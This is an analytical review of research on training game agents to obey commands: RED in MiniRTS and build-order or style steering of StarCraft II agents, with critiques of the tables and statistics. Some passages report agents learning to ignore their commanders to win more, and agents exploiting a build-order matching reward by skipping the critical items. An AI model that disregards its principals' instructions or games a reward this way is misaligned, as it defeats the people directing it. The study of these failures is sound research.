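Xu and colleagues considered two alternatives. Random commands would match the aim of obeying anything a person might say, but they teach the agent to ignore its commander. A network that imitates human commanders would give more sensible commands, but they would still be weak and might keep the agent from discovering better strategies, whereas a blank command lets it explore freely.

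A blank command also removes the most direct incentive to disobey, because the agent can't earn reward by ignoring an order it wasn't given. But the same network also plays with commands, so training it without them can still weaken its obedience. RED therefore keeps returning to the human games during training.

### The training loop

The method works as follows:

1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on the human games.
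2. Improve it by reinforcement learning with the command blank.
3. Save the games it wins.
4. Train it by behaviour cloning on the human games, with their commands, and an equal amount of play from the saved wins, with the command blank.
5. Go back to step 2.

Training has to start from the cloned policy because reinforcement learning from scratch failed completely. Xu and colleagues ran the loop 40 times. Each time, the agent played about 3.3 million steps, and the training program updated the policy in 100 rounds, then went through the cloning data once. The store of wins could hold about 635,000 steps, the same number as in the human training games. Early in training, the agent won too few games to fill the store, so the program kept wins from previous rounds and reused them repeatedly.

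Without the saved wins, step 4 would train the policy only on human play and could undo some of what it had learned about winning. Lu and colleagues tried a similar mixture in their translation game, adding human examples to the sentences that the student imitated. Training became unstable and sensitive to the proportions, and even the best mixture did not beat their combined method. Mixing may work better in RED because commands accompany all of the human games and none of the saved wins, so the network can distinguish the two.

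Xu and colleagues also simplified the actions. Hu and colleagues' executor chose an action for each unit separately, which made reinforcement learning extremely slow. Xu and colleagues' policy chooses one action at each step and marks the units that should perform it, while the others continue what they were doing. When a person had given different actions to different units at once, only the units with the most common type of action were marked in the cloning data. This may have removed some responses to commands that concerned a single unit.

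### A solution that nobody wants

Xu and colleagues raise a concern about their own objective. Reinforcement learning uses only blank commands, and the human games contain none, so the two parts of the objective never apply to the same input. A policy could play to win when the command is blank and imitate people when it is not. It would achieve the highest possible J, and its L would equal the cloned policy's, well within the limit. But under commands it would play no better than the people it copied.

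Under this objective, this policy and one that is also skilful under commands are equally good solutions if both play equally well without commands and both stay within the limit. This is true even if the second policy wins twice as many games when a person is in charge.

A single neural network is unlikely to learn to play with commands and without them separately, because it uses many of the same parameters for both. What it learns about picking targets in uncommanded games can therefore also improve how it carries out "attack". Xu and colleagues note that researchers have often observed this kind of transfer in networks that learn several tasks at once.

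Their intuition is that better actions learned in the agent's own games should carry over to human games with strong players and aggressive commands. The agent's own games mostly pass through positions that lead to a win, and these human games contain similar positions. Games with defensive or biased commanders look less like the agent's own, so they should benefit less.

Theory gives only general support for training one agent to do both. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) derives conditions under which learning one representation for several tasks beats learning each task separately. The benefit depends on the number of tasks, the amount of data and the number of dimensions in the data. These results do not cover a training loop that alternates between winning and imitation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their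 training process is still an open problem, so the case for it rests on experiments.

### The comparison methods

Xu and colleagues compared RED with four other methods.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| RL | Starts from the cloned policy and uses only reinforcement learning with blank commands, never returning to the human games |
| Switch | Uses two separate networks: the cloned policy plays when there is a command, and the RL policy plays when there is none |
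| Joint | Trains one network on winning and imitation at the same time, by maximising J − βL |
| IRL | Trains one network on the game reward plus a second reward, learned from the human games, for acting as a person would under the command |

Switch deliberately implements the unwanted solution with two networks that share nothing, so comparing it with RED tests whether skill carries over. RED won more games than Switch under ideal, random and human-like commands, which is consistent with skill carrying over. Ideal commands give clearer evidence than random ones, because an agent given random commands can also win more by obeying less.

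The ideal commander is a script that can access which unit the enemy is building and orders one that beats it. According to Xu and colleagues, it issues these orders only early in the game and then leaves the command blank. A win under ideal commands therefore reflects both how well the agent follows the opening commands and how well it plays on its own afterwards. Switch changes to a second network when the commands stop, and that network may be poor at continuing a game that another one started.

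The weight β in Joint sets how much imitation counts. Xu and colleagues tried several values and chose 1.

| β | Wins, ideal commands | Wins, no commands | Wins, random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as RL) | 89.3% | 57.5% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 89.9% | 54.9% | 34.3% |
| 1 | 90.2% | 51.8% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 48.4% | 28.9% |

With β at 0, random commands barely lowered the agent's win rate, so it was largely ignoring them. The command had been blank throughout reinforcement learning, which shows that leaving it blank is not enough to preserve obedience. Raising β to 0.5 lowered the win rate by 2.6 percentage points without commands and by 19 points under random commands. Raising β further lowered the win rate without commands again but had a much smaller effect under random commands.

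Xu and colleagues attribute Joint's weaker play without commands to differences between the situations in the human games and those in the agent's own games. Because of these differences, imitating the human games can interfere with learning to win. RED alternates between the two goals instead of combining them in a single update.

The advantage of alternating depends partly on how β is set. In many constrained methods, β is a constraint multiplier that rises when the policy misses its limit and falls when the policy is well within it. Xu and colleagues mostly kept β fixed, but also tested both methods with a β that changed during training. With a changing β, Joint won 93.7% of games under ideal commands and RED won 93.1%, so RED lost its lead there. Without commands, RED still won more games (61.2% against 57.7%). Alternating therefore seems to help the agent's own play more than its ability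 to win under good commands.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from examples of behaviour. A second network learns to distinguish human actions from the agent's, and the agent earns extra reward for actions that look human under the current command. The extra reward did not make the agent obedient. At each of the three weights that Xu and colleagues tried for it, the agent won about as often with random commands as with none. Increasing the weight from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered its win rate without commands from 45.6% to 33.7%.

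The learned reward may not be the only cause. IRL needs commands during reinforcement learning, so Xu and colleagues used the network that imitates human commanders to generate them. They trained RED with blank commands. The comparison therefore changes both the reward and the commands, and the commands turned out to matter a great deal for RED.

The project's code page, *Code for Paper Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, provides the trained policies and explains how to test them, but not how to repeat the training. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from another group, describes RED as the state of the art in MiniRTS and uses its trained policy as a starting point. In a modified game where two agents each control half the units, RED with ideal commands still had the highest win rate. This is evidence that RED plays well, but the experiment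 did not test whether it obeys bad commands.

### What happens when the training changes

Xu and colleagues also trained two other versions of RED, replacing the blank commands with random ones in one version and with commands from the network that imitates people in the other. Both versions won about as often with random commands as with none, so they had learned to ignore the commander. They also won less often than standard RED, both when no commands were given and when ideal commands were given.

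Human-like commands, unlike random ones, carry some information about the game, but the agent can often do better without following them. In Jacob and colleagues' experiments, however, the commander also learned to win, so its commands became worth following.

The saved wins may have made the problem worse. If they still included the commands from training, step 4 taught the agent to copy games it had won by ignoring its commander. Xu and colleagues do not report L for these versions, so we cannot tell whether they broke the limit on imitation or became disobedient while staying within it.

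Another experiment varied the ratio of saved wins to human games in step 4.

| Wins : human games, as printed | Negative log-likelihood | Human actions predicted correctly | Wins, ideal commands | Wins, no commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 3.15 | 68.9% | 87.7% | 54.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 3.13 | 68.5% | 92.6% | 57.8% |
| 1 : 0.5 | 3.00 | 69.0% | 92.0% | 56.1% |
| 1 : 0.25 | 2.92 | 69.2% | 89.6% | 57.0% |

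The printed ratios 2 : 1 and 1 : 0.5 are equal, but their negative log-likelihoods differ (3.15 and 3.00). Xu and colleagues state that a larger share of the agent's own games raises the negative log-likelihood, but the last two rows, as labelled, show the opposite. The numbers would make sense if those rows used more human games than agent wins, so the labels may be reversed.

On that reading, a larger share of human games brings the policy closer to human play, as expected. The win rate under ideal commands peaks at the equal ratio, but it is only 0.6 points higher than in the next row, which could be chance. The drop to 87.7% when wins outnumber human games two to one is less likely to be chance.

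The negative log-likelihood varies by 0.23 across the table, while the share of correct predictions varies by no more than 0.7 points. This can happen because if a policy lowers its probability for the human action from 90% to 60%, it still predicts that action but its negative log-likelihood rises. The equal ratio has the lowest share of correct predictions and the highest win rate under ideal commands. Xu and colleagues did not test the four ratios with random or bad commands, so the table doesn't show which ratio makes the agent most obedient.

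### Where the agent departs from people

To see what RED had changed, Xu and colleagues sorted the held-out commands into five groups by keyword: attack, defend, build, mine and stop. For each group, they compared how often RED and the cloned policy predicted the human action. RED's choices differed from the human actions most often under "attack" and "defend", and least often under "mine" and "stop".

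There are many ways to carry out "attack", depending on which enemy the agent hits and with which units, but few ways to stop. Xu and colleagues believe that RED behaves differently from people under "attack" and "defend" because it has found better ways to carry out these commands. They think this supports their intuition about where skill carries over.

The result for "attack" fits that intuition, but the one for "defend" is less clear. Skill should carry over less to games with defensive commanders if those games look less like the agent's own. But an agent told to defend usually has to fight invading enemies, which it must often do in games it wins too, so the positions may overlap.

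The comparison also cannot distinguish better play from disobedience. A prediction counts as correct only if both the type of action and its target match what the person did with at least one unit. If the command is "attack", hitting a weaker enemy than the person chose counts as wrong, just as running away does.

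## How many wins does obedience cost?

Xu and colleagues judged both skill and obedience mainly by win rate. They compared how often each agent won under good, bad and blank commands. Each win rate covers 1,200 games, repeated with three random seeds.

The opponent was a medium-strength script. According to Xu and colleagues, it picks one of six types of army unit at random at the start of the game, builds three to seven units of that type, attacks, and then keeps its army at that size. Because it never builds a second type, an agent that builds the right counter has a large advantage for the whole game.

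### Five commanders

- The ideal commander asks for a unit that beats the enemy's. Against swordmen, for example, it asks the agent to mine, then to build peasants until there are six, then a stable, then cavalry until there are five.
- The no-command condition is blank from start to finish.
- The random commander sends commands drawn at random, which may contradict each other.
- The human-like commander is Hu and colleagues' commander network.
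- The deliberately bad commander asks for the units that do worst against the enemy's.

The table gives the percentage of games won, with the change from the no-command condition in brackets. RED alternates between winning and imitation, Joint trains on both at once, Switch uses the cloned network whenever there is a command, RL trains only to win, and IRL adds a learned reward.

| Commander | RED | Joint | Switch | RL | IRL |
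|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 51.8 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| Ideal | 92.6 (+34.8) | 90.2 (+38.4) | 78.7 (+21.2) | 89.3 (+31.8) | 57.3 (+11.7) |
| Random | 29.8 (−28.0) | 32.3 (−19.5) | 12.3 (−45.2) | 53.3 (−4.2) | 47.9 (+2.3) |
| Human-like | 11.0 (−46.8) | 11.4 (−40.4) | 7.8 (−49.7) | 43.6 (−13.9) | 48.9 (+3.3) |
| Deliberately bad | 0.9 (−56.9) | 0.4 (−51.4) | 0.2 (−57.3) | 15.9 (−41.6) | 35.0 (−10.6) |

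The reported spread is at most 1.3 points for every agent except IRL, where it reaches 3.9, so most of the differences in the table are much too large to be due to chance.

Learning to obey did not lower RED's win rate in games without commands, where it won as often as RL. Joint's win rate was about six points lower. When RED is given commands, its win rate depends on the commander. An ideal commander raises it by 34.8 points, while a deliberately bad one reduces it to nearly zero.

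The number of wins lost to obedience also changes if RL is the baseline. Under the same commands, RED's win rate was 3.3 points higher than RL's with the ideal commander, but 23.5 points lower with the random one and 32.6 points lower with the human-like one. Someone who only wanted to win and expected commands no better than the human-like ones would do much better with RL.

The drop in wins under human-like commands is surprising, because the same commander network had helped Hu and colleagues' executor. Here it lowered the win rate of every agent except IRL, and four of the five agents won less often with it than with random commands. Xu and colleagues attribute this to having little command data and to the poor quality of most human commands. The people in the recorded games also faced much weaker opponents, so plans that worked for them may have been too slow here. The drop is therefore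 a poor estimate of what an agent would lose by obeying a real person, who could notice that a plan was failing.

The ideal commander and the deliberately bad one differ mainly in which units they request. Neither tests whether an agent would retreat from a battle it was winning, the example that motivated the study. When the enemy builds catapults, the ideal commander sends blank commands for the whole game, because Xu and colleagues found that this worked best. If the six enemy types are equally common, RED's average gain of 34.8 points comes from the other five-sixths of the games, where the gain must average about 42 points.

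### Does losing more games mean obeying more?

Xu and colleagues expect an obedient agent to win much less often under random or human-like commands than under blank ones. They use this criterion to classify RED, Joint and Switch as "command-following" and RL and IRL as "command-ignorant".

Xu and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the blank commands with random ones. They argue that an agent cannot be following commands well if its win rate does not fall as the commands get worse. RL and IRL failed this test. Among the other three agents, RED generally had the highest win rate, which they take as evidence that it plays better while obeying.

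If commands would ruin a game when carried out, and the agent still wins as often as before, it probably isn't carrying them out. But an agent can also lose more games for reasons other than obedience, and the size of the drop in wins doesn't measure how often it obeyed.

The toy formula from the first section makes the difficulty concrete. With RED's own win rate of 57.8%, it becomes

W(q) = (1 − q) × 57.8 + q × w,

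where q is the share of games in which the agent obeys and w is its win rate in those games. Under random commands, W was 29.8%. Many pairs of q and w give that result.

| Share of games in which RED obeys (q) | Wins when it obeys (w) | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 62% | 12.3% | 29.8% |
| 75% | 20.5% | 29.8% |
| 100% | 29.8% | 29.8% |

RED's win rate would be the same in the second and last rows. In the second row, RED disregards the commander in 38% of games and otherwise carries out bad commands no better than Switch, which won 12.3% of its games under random commands. In the last row, RED always obeys and carries out bad commands with some skill. Xu and colleagues favour an explanation like the last row, and they may be right.

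The same doubt applies to the version of RED with a changing weight on imitation. Xu and colleagues report that it won 37.6% of its games under random commands, compared with 29.8% for the standard version. The higher win rate could come from better execution or weaker obedience.

The results under the deliberately bad commander are clearer. RED won 0.9% of those games. If it had played its own way in even 2% of them, wins from that 2% alone should have come to about 1.2% of the total. Under the toy formula, RED therefore obeyed almost every time. But the formula gives an awkward result for RL, which is labelled command-ignorant. RL won 15.9% of its games under bad commands, so it can have played its own way in at most 28% of them and must have obeyed in at least 72%.

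### Commands that mean nothing

The toy formula assumes that an agent plays equally well whether it disregards a command or receives none. A test in the supplement casts doubt on this for RED. Xu and colleagues replaced every word in the ideal commander's commands with the symbol for words outside the network's vocabulary. The agent could still detect a command, but there was nothing in it to obey.

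| Commands | RED | Joint | Switch | RL | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 57.8% | 51.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| Unknown words only | 24.7% | 21.0% | 17.8% | 56.3% | 41.9% |
| Random commands | 29.8% | 32.3% | 12.3% | 53.3% | 47.9% |

RED lost 33.1 points when given commands that contained no request, more than the 28 points it lost when given random commands. Xu and colleagues had interpreted the 28-point loss as a sign of obedience. The pattern is even stronger for Joint.

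RED may have partly learned the unwanted solution to its training objective, which is to play to win when the command is blank and imitate people when it is not, even if the command is meaningless. Switch does this by design. If so, much of RED's drop in wins under random commands comes from playing more like the people it copied, regardless of the commands' content.

Wins may also fall because the network responds to a string of unknown words as if it were some particular command. The ideal commander's script also repeats a request until the agent has built what it asked for, so an agent that cannot read the request may receive meaningless commands for most of the game. In either case, the test shows that wins can fall sharply without any obedience.

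RED's win rate still depends heavily on what the commands say. It was 24.7% with unknown words, 92.6% with ideal commands and 0.9% with bad ones. Comparing ideal with bad commands gives much better evidence of obedience than any comparison with blank commands, because the agent receives readable requests in both cases and only the requested units differ. The gap between ideal and bad commands is 91.7 points for RED, 89.8 for Joint, 78.5 for Switch, 73.4 for RL and 22.3 for IRL. RL's gap is much closer to Switch's than to IRL's, even though RL and IRL share a label.

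RL gets similar results with blank commands and unknown words, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that it ignores commands. But an agent that understood every command would also have good reason to play as usual when given a meaningless one.

### Building the requested unit

Xu and colleagues also tested obedience directly. At the start of a game, they gave the agent a sequence of commands leading to a particular army unit, then checked whether it had built that unit within 30 steps.

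| Requested unit | RED | Joint | Switch | RL | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 96.0% | 97.5% | 90.6% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| Swordman | 94.0% | 96.2% | 83.9% | 95.2% | 70.4% |
| Cavalry | 98.8% | 98.9% | 95.9% | 98.4% | 80.4% |
| Dragon | 88.8% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Archer | 94.6% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 85.7% | 2.3% |
| Catapult | 94.6% | 96.2% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 2.2% |

RL built the requested unit in 82 to 99% of trials. Its average over the six units is 90.9%, the same as Switch's.

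A high success rate does not prove that the command caused the behaviour, a problem that Leenders and colleagues later demonstrated in MicroRTS. Xu and colleagues do not report how often each agent builds each unit without being asked, but RL's six success rates together indicate that it must have responded to at least some of the commands. If it had ignored them all, each rate would be how often it builds that unit by step 30 in any game. The rates add up to 545%, so it would build an average of 5.45 different types of unit by then. That would take all four of the buildings that produce these units, which is hard to believe of an agent with a handful of peasants.

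IRL's rates add up to only 240%. An agent that usually built two or three types of unit early in the game could reach these rates without reading any commands, so the test does not show whether IRL obeyed.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the RL agent did reasonably well. They suggest that it kept a weak ability to follow commands, inherited from the cloned policy it started from, and that building one unit at the start of a game is fairly easy. Following a command in the middle of a complicated battle may be harder.

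This explanation is plausible, and the design of the test supports it. If an agent has a 5% chance of acting on a command at each step, and the command stays in force for 30 steps, the agent will act on it at least once in 79% of trials. A weakly obedient agent can therefore score high on a test that lets it respond at any time in a long window. But the tests with ideal and bad commanders mostly involve the same kind of opening, so they too provide little evidence about obedience later in the game. The random and human-like commanders can issue other kinds of command throughout a game. RL lost fewer wins than RED under both, which fits the idea that RL follows building commands and disregards many others.

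*Code for Paper Grounded Reinforcement Learning* gives settings for all five commanders, including the share of random commands. Other researchers could therefore test the released agents without training anything. They could count how many of each unit an agent builds when given blank commands, or check how it responds to "retreat" late in a game.

### Garbled commands

In another test, Xu and colleagues corrupted the wording of the ideal commands to see how the agents handled unfamiliar ones. The agents had learned from 38,558 different commands.

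| Change to the ideal commands | RED | Joint | Switch | RL | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.6% | 90.2% | 78.7% | 89.3% | 57.3% |
| Add random words, doubling the length | 81.1% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 75.4% | 52.4% |
| Shuffle the words | 77.9% | 78.4% | 68.6% | 75.1% | 50.4% |
| Delete half the words | 61.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.4% |
| Replace half the words with random ones | 56.7% | 51.9% | 27.6% | 59.1% | 47.0% |

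Deleting words from a command did more damage than adding them, probably because a command without the word "cavalry" no longer specifies which unit to build. When half the words in the ideal commands were replaced, RED won about as often as it did with no commands.

Shuffling the words in commands lowered RED's win rate by 14.7 percentage points, although most of these commands would still make sense to a person in any order. Hu and colleagues' executor had predicted human actions almost as well without word order. A network trained only on normal sentences may handle scrambled ones badly, even when the order carries little meaning. RED's win rate also depended on where unknown words were added. In the supplement, Xu and colleagues report that RED won 91.7% of its games when these words came before the command, 87.3% when they came after it and 75.4% when they separated its words.

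Xu and colleagues conclude that noise affects the command-following agents more than the others. IRL was indeed the least affected when words were deleted, replaced or shuffled. But RL lost 27 points when half the words were deleted and 14 when random words were added, while RED lost 32 and 12. Noise in the commands would not affect an agent that ignored them, so RL's losses are further evidence that its opening play depends on the commands.

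### People in command

Xu and colleagues also recruited 28 undergraduates and two doctoral students to play with RED, Switch, Joint and RL. The students received a short list of basic commands, such as "attack", "defend" and "build cavalry", and could also type anything they liked. They played with all four agents, in shuffled order, until they felt familiar with them, and then ranked them by how well each agent followed commands.

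RED had the best average rank, 2.3, followed by Switch with 2.4, Joint with 2.5 and RL with 2.8. Random ranking would give each agent an average of about 2.5. Xu and colleagues conclude that RED was the most obedient, and note that it received the most second places and RL the most last places.

Students ranked each of the four agents first nearly equally often. Xu and colleagues suspect that students favoured whichever agent they met first, because they spent a long time with it while learning the game. Since the order was shuffled, this bias would spread the first places evenly and hide real differences between the agents. In the supplement, Xu and colleagues propose adding a practice stage with a separate agent.

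With 30 students, the average ranks are too close together to put the agents in order. If the students had ranked the agents at random, differences at least this large would appear in roughly half of all such studies. Even the gap of 0.5 between RED and RL is only about 1.5 times the typical random variation. With the same averages, the study would have needed about three times as many students to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The rankings are compatible with RED being the most obedient, but also with no difference between the agents. They do not show that people found RL disobedient in the way its label suggests.

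In the second stage, each student played two games with each agent and tried to win, making 60 games per agent. RED won clearly more often than Switch and Joint. RL won about as often as RED. Xu and colleagues attribute RL's win rate to the fact that it often ignored the commander and played to win.

Another possible explanation for the tie is that RL did well with people partly because it followed their useful commands. The students were trying to win, could send blank commands, and could switch off the fog of war for themselves to see what the enemy was building. They could therefore give commands rather like those of the ideal commander, with which RL won 89.3% of its games and RED 92.6%. Only a record of what the students typed and what the agents did next could separate the two explanations.

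Sixty games are also too few to establish that the two agents were equally good. Over 60 games, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 18. RED could therefore have been considerably better or worse than RL without a statistically detectable difference in their win rates.

Some students wanted dragons because they sounded powerful. Dragons are expensive, and a player who starts with them usually has too few when the first attack comes, so the agents trained by reinforcement learning prefer spearmen, swordmen or cavalry. Xu and colleagues describe one student who noticed that the opponent attacks early and had RED build several guard towers, then a workshop, then dragons. RED placed the towers close together, and they held off the attacks while the workshop produced four dragons. The student then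 typed "scout the map", and RED flew the dragons out, found the enemy and attacked without a further command. Xu and colleagues selected this game as an example, so it doesn't show how often RED behaves this way, but RED won with a plan that it would have been unlikely to choose for itself.

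## What happens when a strong StarCraft II agent is told how to play?

A MiniRTS agent that wins 58% of its games against a script can gain a lot from a good commander, but an agent that plays StarCraft II as well as the best humans has less room to improve and more skill to lose. Researchers first steered such agents without words, by giving them summaries of human games. A later project tried to steer one with nine numbers that represent styles of play.

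### Build orders as commands

StarCraft players describe an opening by its build order, the sequence in which a player makes buildings and units. When Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar, they extracted a summary of each human game, called z, and gave it to the policy as an extra input. The summary lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made and separately records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. The policy is π(a | s, z), where s is everything the agent has observed and done so far. In effect, z is a symbolic command that applies to the whole game.

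AlphaStar first learned by imitation from 971,000 human games. The network predicted each player's actions given the z of that game, but 10% of the time the training program set z to zero, which amounted to giving no command. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's main agents played some games without z and others with a z drawn at random from human games. When given a z, they could earn a reward for matching it in addition to the reward for winning.

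The training program measured the match in build order by edit distance, the number of items one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other. An agent that skips one building but otherwise follows the list has an edit distance of 1. For the rest of z, the program used the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ.

Like a random command in MiniRTS, a randomly drawn z contains no information about the opponent, so AlphaStar's only incentive to follow it comes from the rewards for matching it. That incentive is weak because each type of matching reward was active with a probability of only 25%. AlphaStar therefore often received a build order but no reward for following it.

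Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar build orders from human games to keep its strategies varied, not to make it obedient. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will use flying units badly and lose the first time it builds them, so training discourages it from building them again. It is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build flying units and use them well. The human build orders make the agent keep practising strategies that it would otherwise abandon.

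To see which uses of human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained simpler versions of AlphaStar on one map, with one of the game's three races (factions), and for less time. They compared these versions by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation-trained network | 1,020 |
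| The same, with a penalty for departing from that network's choices | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

In their formula, a player rated d points above another wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400)). The 140 points gained by adding z correspond to winning about 59% of games against the version without z. Penalizing departures from the imitation-trained network gained 380 points, which corresponds to winning about 72% of games.

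Training with z thus made AlphaStar stronger, but the ratings don't show how closely it followed the build orders it received. When AlphaStar played people online and rated above 99.8% of them, it was not given z and chose its own strategy.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) provides a rough check on how much following a build order lowers the win rate. Its agent was similar but built with far less computing power. After imitation alone, it won 90% of its games against the built-in level 7 opponent, whether z was blank or drawn from 174 human games. In MiniRTS, by contrast, random commands cut RED's win rate by about half.

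One reason may be that a highly rated player won each of those 174 games, so a z drawn from them at random is still a sensible plan from start to finish, unlike a series of random commands. Another possibility is that the agent's play depended little on z, which could also produce equal win rates. The matches against people don't show which explanation is right. After reinforcement learning, the agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, but this total combines games with a blank z and games with a z from the agent's top 25.

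### Following most of a build order

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues did measure how closely agents follow z. Their agent, ROA-Star, uses AlphaStar's training method with several changes. They warn that an agent may not follow the z it is given, so they tracked the edit distance between the requested build order and the one the agent carried out. Without this measurement, a low win rate for a build order could mean that the plan is bad or that the agent can't carry it out.

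They also found that agents could easily exploit AlphaStar's reward for matching by making the common military units on the list and skipping the critical ones. For example, one of their 20-item build orders includes a building called a dark shrine and two dark templar, which are cloaked fighters that the shrine makes available. An agent that builds everything except these three items has an edit distance of only 3, even though they are the main purpose of the plan.

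Huang and colleagues therefore tried a stricter reward that counts correct items only until the first mistake. In the dark templar example, an agent that skips the shrine gets no reward after the tenth item. An extra training term raises the probability of the item the agent should have made.

They compared the two methods on six build orders that agents had rarely carried out correctly, measuring how often an agent made the last item after getting all the earlier ones right. After 400 million training steps with AlphaStar's reward, the rate was 0 for all six. With the stricter method, it was between 50% and 80%. These build orders were chosen to be difficult, so AlphaStar may have followed common ones much better. But the results show that a strong agent can be rewarded for following a plan and still learn to follow only the easy parts.

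The stricter training was for agents that search for weaknesses in the main agent, and carrying out neglected plans made them better at finding those weaknesses. ROA-Star received no z in its own matches against professional players, just as AlphaStar had received none online.

### Steering DI-Star with nine numbers

DI-Star is an open-source agent of the same family. SenseTime, the company behind it, claims it reached the level of professional players after five weeks of training. The project describes it, in text reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, as playing at master or grandmaster level, the top two of StarCraft II's seven leagues. The released agents play only as the Zerg race against Zerg players.

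DI-Star inherits AlphaStar's build-order input and processes it in a separate part of its network. The project also offers four more agents, each favouring one style, such as rushing the enemy with roaches (a basic ground unit). A player can change style by loading a different agent, but someone has to train each one.

In *TacticCraft*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wanted a single agent that could change style on request. They searched guides and match analyses for recurring strategies. With help from grandmaster players, they defined eight styles, including early attacks with cheap units, a fast economy on three bases, and a transition to lurkers (units that attack from underground). A ninth category covered games that fit none of these.

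They then took about 50,000 human games between Zerg players, removed those below a certain skill rating, and converted the rest into build orders. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-v3, classified each build order. Ma and colleagues kept the probability that a model assigned to each category, so every game received a "style vector" of nine numbers that sum to 1. A game might be 0.7 "lurker transition", 0.2 "three bases" and 0.1 "unclassified".

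To make DI-Star respond to the vector, they froze its network, so training could not change it, and attached a small network to each of its outputs. These outputs choose the action type, when to act, whether to queue the action, which units perform it, and the target unit and location. DI-Star scores each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The small networks take the style vector as input and raise or lower the scores. Adding 1 to an option's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so a probability of 10% rises to 23%.

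As Ma and colleagues describe them, the small networks receive only the style vector and no information about the game, so the adjustment for a given style would be the same at every moment. It could make a lurker building more likely throughout the game but could not limit that increase to when the economy is safe, so DI-Star's frozen network would have to get the timing right. An adjustment to locations would also favour the same parts of the map wherever the agent's base was.

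To keep the new policy close to the old one, Ma and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If p(a) is the probability that DI-Star gives to option a, and q(a) is the new policy's probability, the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a) / q(a)].

It is zero when the two policies agree exactly. If DI-Star is split evenly between two actions and the new policy gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.22. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from the imitation-trained network is of the same kind. In *TacticCraft*, training minimises

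L = E[Σ α_h · KL(p_h ‖ q_h)],

where the sum runs over the outputs h, and the weight α_h sets how strongly the penalty holds that output to DI-Star's choices.

### Falling win rates

Ma and colleagues tested four sets of weights against the level 10 built-in opponent, the highest of the game's ten levels. Opponents at the top three levels cheat by getting extra resources or seeing what should be hidden (Vinyals et al., 2017).

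| Configuration | Weights on the KL penalty | Wins after 1,000 steps | After 5,000 | After 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for every output | 80.65% | 31.25% | 14.29% |
| B | 10 for action type and queueing, 3 for selecting units, 1 for timing and target unit, 0 for location | 83% | 36% | 14% |
| C | 1 for timing, 10 for everything else | 87% | 27% | 18% |
| D | 100 for every output | 89% | 34% | not reported |

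Ma and colleagues call the columns epochs, which usually means complete passes through the data. But their settings specify two epochs and 100,000 training steps, so the columns almost certainly count steps. The settings also include a warm-up over the first 20,000 steps, during which the updates gradually increase to full size. All the results therefore come from early in the planned training, before the warm-up ended, and the agent was already losing most of its games.

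Ma and colleagues interpret the decline as a trade-off. They think the agent keeps DI-Star's skill at first and then specialises in particular styles, which makes it worse against a general opponent. They also suggest that configuration C is a good balance because it had the highest win rate after 7,000 steps.

The evidence for C is weak. Ma and colleagues do not state how many games they played. Configuration A's percentages match 25 wins in 31 games, 5 in 16 and 1 in 7, so the last may come from as few as seven games. The other percentages are whole numbers, which would fit 100 games each. With 100 games each, C's four-point lead over B could easily be chance, and C had the lowest win rate after 5,000 steps. The overall decline, however, is far too large to be chance.

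### Did the agent specialise or just get worse?

If the agent lost games because it was specialising, it should have followed the requested styles more closely as its win rate fell. Ma and colleagues report no measure of this, such as how often the agent built lurkers when the vector specified them compared with when it specified something else.

The printed loss doesn't train the agent to learn a style either, because it contains only the penalty for differing from DI-Star and no reward for matching the style vector. The small networks initially add zero to every score, so the two policies start out identical and the loss starts at zero, its minimum. Training on this loss alone would leave DI-Star's play unchanged. Since the win rate collapsed, the actual training must have included something else.

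The small networks were probably learning to imitate human players. The published settings include a second list of weights, one for each output, of the kind used when a network learns to predict human actions. Imitation could have taught the networks something about style, because each recorded game came with its style vector, but it could also have made the agent weaker for reasons unrelated to style. According to DI-Star's project description, its imitation-trained agent plays at diamond level, below the agent trained by reinforcement learning.

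The style vector may have added little information because DI-Star already takes a build order as input. According to a comment in the settings, the network receives a build order in 80% of cases during imitation. If this applied here, the frozen network usually had a more detailed description of the player's plan than the style vector's nine numbers. Ma and colleagues do not say which build order, if any, DI-Star received in the test games.

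Ordinary damage during training would also make win rates fall. A frozen network can still play worse, because even a small added network can spoil its good decisions by adding the wrong amounts to their scores. The penalty was supposed to prevent this, but its strength made little visible difference. Configuration D's penalty was 100 times as strong as A's, yet after 5,000 steps D won 34% of its games and A won 31%. If the penalty had worked as intended, D should have stayed much closer to DI-Star.

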